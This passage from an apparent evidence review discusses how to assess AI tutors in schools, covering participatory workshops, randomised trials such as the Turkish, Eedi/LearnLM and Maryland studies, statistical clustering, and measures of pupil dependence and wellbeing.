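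Participants outside rich countries talk more about conditions at home. In *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026), one teacher said that pupils need a private space to practise speaking without hesitation. Another expected parents to allow the chatbot but struggle to guide its use. The women in Afghanistan faced more serious risks. Some shared devices with relatives, and one described an AI tool suggesting a dating app as a programming project, which could cause trouble if her family saw it. They wanted a tool that worked offline and in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, to fit between household duties.

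Like the British students, the Afghan women valued a patient tutor who was always available. But after heavy use, some had noticed that they had only "the illusion of learning". They pointed out that exams would reveal this to students in formal education, while they themselves could go a long time without finding out. An AI tutor for people outside school therefore needs to include tests that learners take without its help.

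### Consent and the power of adults

Children can hardly refuse an activity that their teacher runs in lesson time, so a school should ask both the parents and the child for consent, offer an equally pleasant alternative and let children leave partway through without giving a reason. It should also explain beforehand that adults will keep most things private but must act if a child appears to be in danger.

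The person who gives permission may also be someone the participants need to talk about. One of the Afghan women could take part only with the help of a male gatekeeper. The researchers involved him at the consent stage but kept him out of the discussion, and he set no conditions on what she could say. Head teachers are in a similar position, because they have to approve the workshop but teachers may be reluctant to criticise a purchase in front of the head who made it.

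For *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (2025), 37 American pupils aged 9 and 10 discussed generative AI with their usual technology teacher, who tried to stop any one child from dominating. This helps to limit the power children have over each other, but does less to limit the teacher's own. A pupil who uses ChatGPT for homework has good reason not to say so in front of the person who marks it. In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), student leaders helped to run workshops on AI policy for a graduate design course, partly so that people would feel safe admitting how they used AI. Older pupils could help to run workshops for younger ones in the same way.

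Some researchers go further and treat children as equal design partners. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) uses this approach, called Cooperative Inquiry, in which adults and children build and revise ideas together. That kind of relationship takes time to establish. Children's Parliament worked with the same four Scottish classes for two years, using music, animation, dance and printmaking as well as discussion. Three children from each class acted as "Investigators", who brought the classes' findings together and presented them to officials. By the end, these children presumably knew far more about AI than most of their age group, which made them better advocates but less representative of other pupils.

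Using AI during a workshop can expose children to inappropriate content. In the Turing Institute's workshops, simple prompts occasionally produced such content, which the researchers did not show to the children. A school that gives 30 pupils live access to a chatbot may not be able to keep it from them.

### Does taking part change the decision?

Organisations can invite people to a workshop and then ignore them. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give people. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, which she did not count as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because the people in charge still make the decision. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, where participants can negotiate or decide for themselves.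 She argued that participation without a redistribution of power is "empty and frustrating" for the powerless, and lets those in charge claim that they considered every side.

Sending parents a letter to say that the school has bought an AI tutor is informing. Holding a workshop without promising to act on what participants say is consultation. Putting two hand-picked teachers on a committee that can outvote them is placation. Giving a panel of staff and parents the power to block the contract is partnership. By this standard, the LearnLM workshops were consultation, since Google DeepMind kept control of every decision about the product.

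*Power to the People* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) applies similar concerns to AI. It warns that companies can co-opt participation for their own purposes and that people often confuse it with other activities, and it asks who mainly benefits. One of its more encouraging cases is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collected recordings from its community to build speech technology and kept control of the data. When a supplier uses pupils' conversations to improve its next product, the pupils also contribute to AI, but they have no such control.

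The timing of a consultation also limits its influence. In June 2026 the Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members, asked the British government to involve tutors before introducing AI tutoring tools for disadvantaged pupils in England. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that the government had awarded contracts that week to eight suppliers, who were to design the tools with teachers. The association argued that teachers mostly use AI for preparation and administration, while tutors know how one-to-one teaching works. It also wanted smaller trials first, and safeguards in case a child told the AI about abuse.

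Tutors have a commercial interest, since free AI tutoring could take some of their customers. This is a reason to check their claims but not to exclude them, and the suppliers have a commercial interest too. Carl Morris, the association's vice-president, also pointed out that designing a tool with teachers doesn't put an educator beside the child who uses it. By then, tutors could no longer influence the choice of suppliers, but the government could still change the supervision rules and the size of the trials. In NEU's *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech*, nine education unions (ten in a later version) asked for involvement "at every stage", which would avoid this problem.

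Some consultations do influence policy. One of the Scottish children's 12 calls to action was that AI should support teachers, not replace them, and similar words appear in the Scottish Government's draft guidance for schools. Judy Robertson, a professor who worked on a curriculum framework for AI, credits the project's staff with putting children's rights at the framework's centre. Children's Parliament collected this evidence about its own work, but Robertson's account is specific enough to be persuasive. However, the evidence concerns the wording of documents, and the charity says it is too early to report lasting educational effects.

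A decision can also follow participants' wishes closely without helping learners. In *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025) worked with 20 vocational lecturers in Singapore. In workshops of four to six, the lecturers scored possible tools for feasibility, impact, value to users and fit with their values. A chatbot got 18 points out of 20, a mobile app 14 and an improved learning platform 11. The lecturers also set limits to prevent students from depending on the chatbot.

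The lecturers were pleased with the result, and their average rating of their capacity to give personalised feedback rose from 2.15 to 4.10 on a five-point scale. But in one course, students with the chatbot averaged 68.8% in the exam, while two groups without it averaged 68.0% and 51.4%. In another, the averages were 37.9% with the chatbot and 38.7% without. These comparisons were between cohorts, not randomised groups, so they can't establish whether the chatbot helped. Lecturers also noticed that weaker students used it intensively and checked its answers less, which they saw as signs of the dependence they had foreseen and tried to prevent through the design.

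Yunus and colleagues wanted to build a tool "with lecturers, for lecturers", but students had no part in the workshops. Giving teachers more power doesn't automatically give pupils any. The highest level of participation is also not always best, since nine-year-olds can tell a school that a hint made them feel stupid but should not have to negotiate the school's data contract. A sensible arrangement is for organisers to say before the workshop which decisions are still open, reply to every request with a reason, and let a panel of pupils and staff veto a decision that matters to them, such as renewing the licence.

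None of these projects compared similar schools that made the same decision with and without participation, which would be the fairest test of whether participation improves results. Finding overlooked harms and being fair to the people affected by the decision are stronger reasons to run workshops.

### How common, and what people will really do

A workshop is much better for discovering a concern than for measuring how common it is. If one teacher in ten would raise a particular problem, a random group of 34 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But if half of the 34 raised a problem, the 95% confidence interval for its prevalence among all teachers would run from about 33% to 67%. Teachers in the same group also influence one another. With groups of seven and a correlation of 0.2 between members' answers, 34 teachers provide as much information as about 15 independent ones,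 and the interval widens to roughly 25% to 75%. The estimate is even less reliable if the participants volunteered. To find out how common a concern is, the school should ask about it in a survey of all staff or pupils.

Participants' feelings at the end of a good session are not very reliable either. The Afghan women's average score on a scale of aspirations rose from 31.5 to 34.8 between the start and end of their workshop, an increase of one standard deviation. But the study had no comparison group, so three hours of respectful attention might have had the same effect without any mention of AI. Nobody measured whether the change lasted.

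People are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. The learners in the LearnLM workshops felt more comfortable asking an AI for clarification, but pupils in the Tennessee trial mostly practised without writing to their AI tutor. The three adults learning Python didn't want the tutor to give too much away, yet some university students switched off the guardrails to get full solutions.

Even accurately described preferences may conflict with learning. *Co-Designing LLM Tutors for Student Success* (Rai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups and chat logs from a programming course at Georgia State University. Some students liked tutors that asked them questions, while others found this frustrating and wanted the tutor to point straight to the error. The researchers recommend letting students switch between the two. This would probably please both groups, but a school would need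 to test students without AI help to find out whether those who choose the direct version learn less.

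## Measuring effects on learning

When a pupil solves an equation with an AI tutor, the mark reflects the work of both. The tutor can raise practice marks either by teaching pupils what to do or by doing it for them, and a school can't tell which from the marks alone. It therefore has to measure performance with the tutor separately from performance on an unaided test.

Some people object that pupils will have AI for the rest of their lives, so the result they get with AI is the one that matters. This is reasonable for some skills, since few employers care whether an accountant can do long division. But schoolwork builds on itself. A pupil who needs a chatbot to solve x + 3 = 7 will have trouble following simultaneous equations, or noticing that the chatbot has solved the wrong problem. An assessor can also test the objection by letting both groups use AI on a further set of problems. If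 pupils learned to use AI well by practising with the tutor, they should beat the control group on those problems, even if they do worse without AI.

### Three ways to practise in a Turkish school

The trial by Bastani and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, measured both kinds of performance in the same students. In autumn 2023, the researchers randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school to one of three groups. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then everyone sat a test without AI. The control group practised with textbooks and notes. The second group also had the plain GPT-4 chatbot as a tutor, and the third also had the version that gave hints and withheld answers.

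The results given earlier, such as the 17% fall in test grades after the chatbot, are relative to the control group's average. If the control group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 both times (an invented figure), the results would look like this:

| | Practice | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 30 | 30 |
| Plain chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 68 | about 30 |

A school that looked only at how students performed during practice would rank the chatbot above the textbook. It would also overrate the hint-giving tutor, because students who used it did much better in practice but ended up roughly where they would have been without it.

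The two tutors differed in the information they had as well as in their willingness to give answers. GPT-4 alone solved these problems correctly only about half the time, so the researchers gave the hint-giving version the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. Some of the chatbot's harm could therefore have come from wrong explanations. That is much less of a concern for a school buying a tutor today, because GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and current models seldom get school maths wrong. A tutor that readily gives answers could still harm learning, however. In the fractions experiment described earlier, the assistant was GPT-5 and had the correct solutions, yet people still did worse once they lost access to it.

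### Is it enough to withhold answers?

A school might conclude that it should buy whichever tutor guards its answers most strictly. Later trials make this look too simple.

In the Tennessee trial, Khanmigo was set up to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Oreopoulos and Low found about the same gain as Khan Academy produces without it. The headline of Barshay (2026) sums up the difficulty: *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. Withholding answers stops the tutor from doing the pupil's thinking, but it can't make the pupil start thinking.

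*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that tighter limits could reduce the benefit. The study randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to use a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor available only after they had read on their own for a while, or a textbook with the same tutor available throughout. Access to the tutor raised exam performance by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait. This doesn't contradict the Turkish result, because the restriction concerned when students could ask for help, not whether the tutor gave answers away. The participants were also adults whose reward depended on the exam. A 14-year-old with unrestricted access and nothing at stake until June may behave differently.

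How an AI tutor is built into an exercise also seems to affect learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring with ordinary maths software among more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, and tested them again a week later. Pupils practised more slowly but more accurately with AI. Results on the later test were most encouraging when the researchers built the AI into mastery practice, in which pupils must show they can do one exercise before moving on. Even these gains were only marginally significant, and they were concentrated on material that pupils had practised.

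In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), a randomised trial at Harvard, college students learned more when an AI tutor presented new material than when they attended an active-learning class. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software chose the next practice problem for students learning Python, and their exam scores improved. The researchers attribute this gain mainly to greater engagement. Students with the tutor did get harder problems on average, but the estimated effect of difficulty on exam scores was 0.42 with a standard error of 0.36, which is too uncertain to explain the gain. Harder problems appeared to help only students who already knew some Python. Engagement is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself because it rests partly on ruling out alternatives.

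### A tutor with a human behind it

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an arrangement with tighter safeguards, involving 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools in May and June 2025. Eedi is a maths platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use in lessons, and LearnLM is Google's model for teaching.

When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to either written hints or live chats. They also randomised each chat, so that either a human tutor worked alone or LearnLM drafted the messages. A human tutor read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

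| Share of answers correct | Written hints | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later attempt on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The top row is weak evidence of learning, because pupils were retrying a question they had just discussed. The bottom row is the closest to an unaided test. LearnLM's lead over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it was ahead. This is promising for a trial they call exploratory, but the outcome was a single multiple-choice question, answered soon after the chat on the platform that provided the tutoring.

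The trial cannot show what LearnLM would do without supervision. Tutors approved 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and changed only a character or two, usually an emoji, in about another 2%. At that approval rate, if edits fell at random, only 17% (0.744⁶) of chats with six drafts would go through untouched. Edits probably cluster in difficult chats, so the true share is likely to be higher. The most common reason for an edit, behind 44% of them, was to stop LearnLM from wearing a pupil out with questions, which it would have kept asking without a tutor. One tutor described children losing all interest in the question at that point.

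The safety record has the same limitation. Tutors found no harmful content and only five factual errors, but they looked only among the messages they had edited or rewritten. The count would not include any mistake that a tutor overlooked and approved.

A reader commenting on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* objected that pupils in the LearnLM chats in effect had two tutors. The objection is right, so the trial's results are useful to schools that intend to keep a human tutor involved, but not to schools that want pupils to use the software alone. *Research Notes*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, therefore goes beyond the trial's evidence when it suggests that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

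Because the platform randomly assigned a tutor for each new chat, the same pupil could have a human tutor on Monday and LearnLM on Wednesday. This design is efficient for comparing single chats, but it can't measure the effect of a whole term with either tutor.

A larger trial should help with that. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) is the registration for a study of about 1,200 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten British schools, with each pupil staying in one arm for the whole trial:

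| Arm | Pupils | Help after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | Standard written material and practice |
| 2 | 375 | Supervised AI that sees the question, the answer and the misconception |
| 3 | 375 | Supervised AI that also sees the pupil's history |
| 4 | 225 | Human tutor alone |

The main outcome is the change in scores on STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company. This is a much better measure of learning than success on the next Eedi question. The tutoring was due to run from 13 April to 21 June 2026. The registration, last updated on 13 April, lists the trial as "in development" and gives no results.

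Human tutors supervise the AI in both AI arms, so this trial will not test unsupervised tutoring either. It is designed primarily to compare the two AI arms with each other, with an expected 58.6% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations and a 99.2% chance of detecting one of 0.20. The groups without AI are smaller, so comparisons with them will be less sensitive. If the AI and human arms do not differ significantly, a supplier may well advertise them as equally effective, even though the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.10. Eedi also plans an American trial with the company Imagine Learning.

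### Why a thousand pupils can count as two hundred

Eedi can assign pupils to trial groups individually because the software responds to each one separately. Most school trials have to assign whole classes, since a teacher can't easily reorganise lessons around a tutor that only half the class uses. Assigning whole classes provides less information than assigning the same number of pupils individually. Pupils in a class share a teacher, a timetable and often a similar level of attainment, so each additional pupil from that class adds less information than the first.

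Statisticians measure the similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation in scores that lies between classes. If ρ is 0, classmates are no more alike than strangers. If it is 1, everyone in a class gets the same score, and testing one pupil would do. For classes of m pupils, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

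If a study has 1,000 pupils in classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. The sample then provides as much information as about 217 independent pupils (1,000 / 4.6). With half the pupils in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.27 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An analyst who ignored the grouping into classes would report 0.12 instead and might mistake a chance difference for an effect.

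Adding pupils to the same classes barely helps. If the 40 classes had 50 pupils each, the sample would double to 2,000, but it would provide only as much information as about 240 independent pupils, up from 217. Doubling the number of classes instead would double the information. The school in the earlier example, which wanted to rule out a loss of 0.10, would need about 1,570 pupils per group if the trial assigned pupils individually, but about 7,200 if it assigned classes of 25 with the same ρ. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores reduces these numbers, often by a lot, because much of the difference between classes existed before the trial.

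The extreme case is a study with one class per group. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes an economics professor who taught two back-to-back sections of a course with the same lectures and exams, and encouraged the 29 students in one of them to use AI. Those students were more engaged and confident, but the exam scores did not differ. Having the same professor for both sections removes one important difference, but no statistical method can separate the effect of AI from whatever else distinguished the two groups. Even without that problem, a comparison of two groups of 29 students would reliably detect only effects of about 0.74 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than most teaching methods achieve.

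Repeated answers from one pupil, like results from pupils in one class, can't be treated as independent. In the LearnLM trial, the interval for how pupils given written hints did on the next unit ran from 54.2% to 58.2%. An interval that narrow would take about 2,400 independent answers, but the answers came from fewer than 165 pupils. The interval is right only if each pupil's answers resemble one another very little. This affects the comparison between hints and tutoring, where each pupil was assigned to one or the other, much more than the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors, where the same pupils had both.

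### What happened in Maryland

Clustering also matters in the University of Maryland trial. In autumn 2025, as Barshay describes, Jing Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the university's AI assistant to their courses. Liu and colleagues randomised within groups of identical or similar courses to avoid comparing, for example, a biology lecturer with an English one.

The trial had 2,379 students, about 79 per instructor. If ρ were 0.15, the design effect would be about 12.7 and the trial would provide about as much information as 187 independent students. The true effect would then have to be about 0.41 standard deviations for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Matching similar courses should allow it to detect smaller effects, but the reported fall in grades of 0.37 is still close to the smallest effect such a trial can reliably detect. Significant estimates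 from such a trial tend to be too large, because an estimate close to the true effect would often not have been significant. The abstract of the October release, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives the estimate from sections of the same course but not the smaller, less certain one across all courses.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that many of the main claims in the paper he critiques are unsupported or wrong. His best evidence is the paper's own usage figures. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, about 40% of those had a single session, and most courses had almost no use. With so little use, he would expect an effect close to zero. Because the 15% refers only to students with access, the larger and less believable of the earlier estimates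 of users' losses applies.

The assistant also did little tutoring. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the professor selected. By default, it gave answers directly. Professors could choose a mode that guided students towards an answer instead, but only two were using it at the end of the term. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues say their findings apply to the assistant as configured, not to tutoring with more guidance.

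Activity fell more broadly than grades did. In sections of the same course, students with access took part less in online activities, viewed fewer course pages (−0.37 standard deviations) and were active on fewer days (−0.51). Some of this could be harmless, for example if a student asked the assistant for a deadline instead of opening the syllabus. But participation included quizzes and assignments, which often count towards a grade, so a student who skipped them could lose marks without having learned less.

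Final grades are also a poor substitute for an unaided test. Professors normally set and mark the work, and in this trial the researchers randomised the professors. If those with the assistant happened to mark more strictly or set fewer online activities, the results would look much the same. A short common exam in each set of matched courses would have been more informative. The trial gives a university good reason not to assume that adding a chatbot is harmless, but it provides little evidence of how an AI tutor affects learning when students use one.

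### Two studies from Cambridge

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reports a study in which AI maths tuition was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. It also reports that the researchers consider the evidence for AI tutors "lacking", while the British government plans to offer them to disadvantaged pupils.

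Speed, accuracy and feedback are qualities of the teaching that experts can judge from a transcript. "Less effective" could mean that pupils learned less or that raters preferred the human's lessons, and the announcement's summary is unclear about which. An assessor should therefore count the study as evidence about the quality of tutoring, and treat it as evidence about learning only if the full paper includes a test of pupils.

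People could easily confuse it with a University of Cambridge trial reported the same week. According to a Xinhua report on the Chinese site 东方财富网, *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), the researchers randomly divided students aged 16 to 18 at one English college into three groups. The students worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds, with help from Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. Both the AI tutor and the teacher gave hints but withheld answers.

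In a trial reported by Xinhua, researchers analysed the answers of 149 students, and those with a teacher solved the most problems. Students with AI reported more effort in the second round than those with a teacher, which might mean that the AI kept them going or that it left them with more to do. Xinhua's account mentions no later test without help, so the number of problems solved is best read as performance with a tutor. A good teacher may simply get students through hard problems faster, which would not show whether they could solve similar ones the following week.

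### What the reviews add

Two reviews from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative put these trials in context. In the March 2026 review by Fesler and colleagues, 14 of the 20 causal papers concerned students. Seven were experiments in universities, and seven involved high school students in Turkey, Britain, Germany, Brazil, and Belgium and Spain. None tested younger children. The review covered papers available by October 2025 and left out older tutoring software that did not use language models, so it does not show how well computers have worked in maths lessons more generally.

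Its main findings on students were:

- AI improved maths practice, programming projects and writing while students had access to it.
- Results were mixed when students worked without it.
- AI could make work easier and more pleasant at the expense of deeper thinking.
- Tools with teaching guardrails, such as step-by-step reasoning in place of answers, were more promising than general chatbots.

"Mixed" here means that some tools appear to help and others to harm, not that the effect is about zero. A school couldn't use an average across these tools to judge the one it is being offered. The last finding rests on few trials, and the results for Khanmigo and from Fischer and colleagues both complicate it.

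By November, the AI Hub for Education, the part of SCALE that produces the reviews, counted 52 causal papers. The 32 additions appeared between October 2025 and June 2026, and five of them studied students in American schools, which none of the earlier papers had done. The reviewers still advise against generalising from them to American schools as a whole. Their cut-off also excludes the Maryland trial, published in October, and the mastery-practice trial with 6,000 pupils, published in August. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* quotes Susanna Loeb, a co-author of both reviews, as seeing no "solid research showing that AI tutoring can work in the U.S. at scale". Some trials since then have had encouraging results, but a school still can't expect its own results to match a published average effect.

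### Short trials and narrow tests

Many of the experiments that Fesler and colleagues reviewed were brief, and some lasted a single session of 20 minutes. A short trial can overstate a tutor's effect, since pupils may work harder with something new and may forget what they learned by the following month. It can also understate the effect, because a class may need several weeks to learn to ask useful questions and a teacher may need a term to work out which exercises suit the tutor.

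The larger problem is that realistic effects take time to build up. If the Tennessee trial's gain of 0.06 standard deviations grew evenly over the school year, the gain in a six-week trial would be about 0.01, which is too small for any school to detect.

Researchers can get larger effects from a short trial by testing only what pupils practised. Suppose pupils use a tutor for two of the 12 topics on a year-end exam and gain 0.30 standard deviations on those two. If the topics carry equal weight, the gain on the whole exam will be only about 0.05. Both figures are correct, but a supplier will probably quote the first. An assessor comparing tutors should check that their tests were similarly broad. Ideally, the assessor should also ask for both a narrow test soon after practice and a broader one some months later.

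### When the maker runs the test

Suppliers constantly test their own products, usually on something quicker to measure than learning. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes live experiments on Khanmigo, in which another language model scored the conversations and the team corrected for that model's known error rate. After the team narrowed the instructions for the part of the system that checks the maths and passes advice to the tutor, Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85.5% less often, but pupils' "cognitive engagement" fell by 18.1%.

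It is unclear whether pupils learned more or less after that change. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first number and leave out the second, and the team deserves credit for publishing both. These tests are useful for catching faults quickly, but only a test that pupils take unaided could show which result mattered more for their learning.

Makers also run trials that do measure learning, including both Eedi trials. A maker's involvement doesn't make the results false, and few other organisations can randomise help inside a commercial product. The danger is that a company can make choices after seeing the data, such as which outcome to put in the headline. Eedi registered its 2026 trial four days before the tutoring was due to start and named STAR Maths as the main outcome, so readers will notice if the report leads with something else. A school can ask any supplier for a similar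 registration and for the results of trials that found no effect.

### When the model has already gone

By the time a trial's results are published, the supplier has often replaced the model it tested. The Turkish trial took about two years to reach a journal. The Maryland results came out about a year after the term began, and the assistant had used an ageing model even then. Google moved LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main models, so according to a footnote in the LearnLM paper, anyone repeating the trial should use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

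Old trials are still useful, but some of their findings go out of date sooner than others. GPT-4's mistakes in algebra are now mostly of historical interest. Teenagers' behaviour when AI can finish their homework for them has probably changed much less. A more capable model could even do more harm to learning, because pupils have less reason to check an answer that is nearly always right. It might also be better at detecting confusion and stopping its questions at the right time, which was LearnLM's main weakness according to the people who supervised it. An assessor has to test for both effects, because neither can be inferred from the model's scores on maths problems.

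Trials should record the model, its instructions and the date of every change. When the supplier replaces the model, the school can immediately repeat the quick tests, such as scripted conversations in which a simulated pupil presses the tutor for the answer. To track learning, a district with 40 classes could choose ten at random each half-term to go without the tutor, rotating them so that nobody misses out for long, and give every class the same short unaided test. One round would detect only a large effect, but two or three years of rounds would provide a reasonable trial of the tutor as pupils actually used it, including its updates.

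## Measuring dependence, wellbeing and relationships

A pupil who uses an AI tutor can do as well as her classmates on a test taken without it and still have changed in important ways. She may put off homework until the tutor is available, give up sooner on hard problems, or ask the tutor questions she used to ask her teacher. Assessors need other measures for these effects, and most of those measures are easy to misread.

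| Effect | What it means | How to measure it | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | She copes worse without the tutor than if she had never had it | Tasks without AI, some of them weeks later | She misses a useful tool but has lost no skill |
| Confidence and persistence | How well she expects to do alone, and how long she keeps trying | Predicted marks against real ones; problems skipped | Skipping a problem she can't do may be sensible |
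| Help-seeking | Whom she asks when stuck, and for what | Transcripts and lesson observation | Fewer questions may mean less confusion |
| Emotional attachment | She turns to the tutor for comfort or company | Questionnaires and interviews | She would miss it only for homework |
| Time with people | How much she talks with teachers and classmates | Timed observation of lessons | Some of the lost talk was about football |

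Questionnaires are more trustworthy when they use a validated scale, a set of statements that researchers have tested, for example by checking that scores predict behaviour. The Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire, written for American college students around 1990, covers confidence, effort, help-seeking and work with classmates. But it predates chatbots, so a pupil who asks ChatGPT everything could honestly agree with its statement about working alone without help from anyone. A school should try out an old scale on a few pupils and ask what they thought each statement meant.

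### A lost skill or a missing tool?

Cognitive offloading means using something outside your head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the thinking a task requires. People do it constantly and often sensibly. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) therefore warns that a drop in performance after a tool is withdrawn does not prove that the tool did damage.

Suppose a pupil gets nine problems out of ten right with the tutor and six without it. If similar pupils who never had the tutor also get six, her score drops only because the help is gone. If they get eight, using the tutor has lowered her unaided score by two. For a child, the most likely reason is that she missed practice the others got, since she was still learning the skill and had little to forget. Both patterns appeared in the Turkish trial, where students who had used the hint-giving tutor did as well as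 the control group and those who had used the plain chatbot did worse.

### Giving up sooner

The best experimental evidence on persistence comes from the three experiments by Liu and colleagues, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so the researchers treated a skip as a sign that someone had stopped trying. These are the skip rates on the last three problems, which everyone faced without AI:

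| Experiment | People analysed | Had AI earlier | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 8% | 1% |

The first version had the exclusion problem described earlier, which probably left a stronger control group. In the repeat, chance could easily explain the difference in skipping. Only the reading experiment, the smallest of the three, gives a clear result without the exclusion problem. The evidence that people give up sooner is therefore weaker than the evidence that they score lower.

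In the reading experiment, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the control group. Part of this 13-point gap arose because the AI group skipped more questions. On the questions they attempted, the AI group got about 83% right (0.76 / 0.92) and the control group about 90% (0.89 / 0.99). If the AI group had skipped as few questions as the control group, and had done as well on the extra questions as on the others, the gap would have shrunk to about seven points. It would have shrunk less if people mostly skipped the hardest questions.

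How people used the assistant may matter too. In the repeated fractions experiment, those who mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints skipped 5%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may already have been more likely to skip problems. The groups did similarly on a pretest, but it had only three easy problems, too few to reveal much about anyone's determination.

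Liu and her co-authors suggest two explanations. Once people have seen answers arrive in seconds, working alone may feel slow. Or people who haven't struggled through problems may not find out what they are capable of. If the change of pace is the cause, people might readjust after a few more problems, whereas learning what you can do takes practice. Three problems at the end of a 15-minute session can't show which explanation is right. A school could set pupils ten problems without AI, then ten more a week later, and record how long they work before giving up.

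Confidence is easier to measure, but the measure is only useful alongside a mark. A pupil who predicts eight out of ten on an unaided test and gets five is overconfident. *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media. Of those who used AI for schoolwork, 66% said it helped them understand the work, but 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments, so at least 5% must have agreed with both statements. Such feelings are an unreliable guide to learning because, as Fesler and colleagues note, some of the practice that best helps people remember material feels less effective while they are doing it. A tutor that makes algebra feel easy could raise a pupil's confidence without improving her algebra.

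### What pupils say about relying on AI

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. A fifth of those who used AI said it would be hard to go without it for a month. Of those who used it for homework, 16% said homework was difficult to start or finish without it. Of all AI users, 11% sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Overall, 29% of AI users and 52% of daily users gave at least one of these three answers.

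The three questions are not a validated scale, and they measure different things. A boy who would miss making silly pictures with AI counts the same as a girl who can't begin an essay without it. "AI" also included search summaries and image generators. In the schoolwork survey, only 14% of the teens who used AI for school used a tutor such as Khanmigo. These surveys therefore give a school a useful baseline, but little evidence of how an AI tutor affects children.

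Small changes in wording can also affect the results a lot. When Common Sense Media asked whom children would turn to first for help with schoolwork, given the choice, 25% of those aged 13 to 15 and 38% of those aged 16 and 17 picked a chatbot. A few weeks later, it asked teens what they usually did first when stuck, and only 10% said they used an AI tool. The second question asked about usual behaviour rather than preference, and it added the options of working it out alone (chosen by 25%) and searching the internet (22%). Even among the teens who named an adult, a friend or an AI tool, only 20% named the tool.

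Use of AI for emotional support is even harder to measure. In autumn 2025, 12% of American teens told Pew Research Center that they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. In the census of 9- to 17-year-olds, 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all the children, had used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems. Only 13% of users did so at least weekly, so perhaps many of them would not call one conversation about a falling-out "emotional support".

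Some survey questions cover other people's behaviour as well as the respondent's own. CSBA's *AI’s risks and benefits according to teachers and students* describes a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which students reported whether "they or a friend" had potentially troubling conversations with AI. If 5% of pupils have had such a conversation and each pupil knows whether ten friends have, 43% could truthfully answer yes (1 − 0.95¹¹). A school that wants to know how many pupils are affected should ask pupils only about their own conversations.

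### Heavy use has several causes

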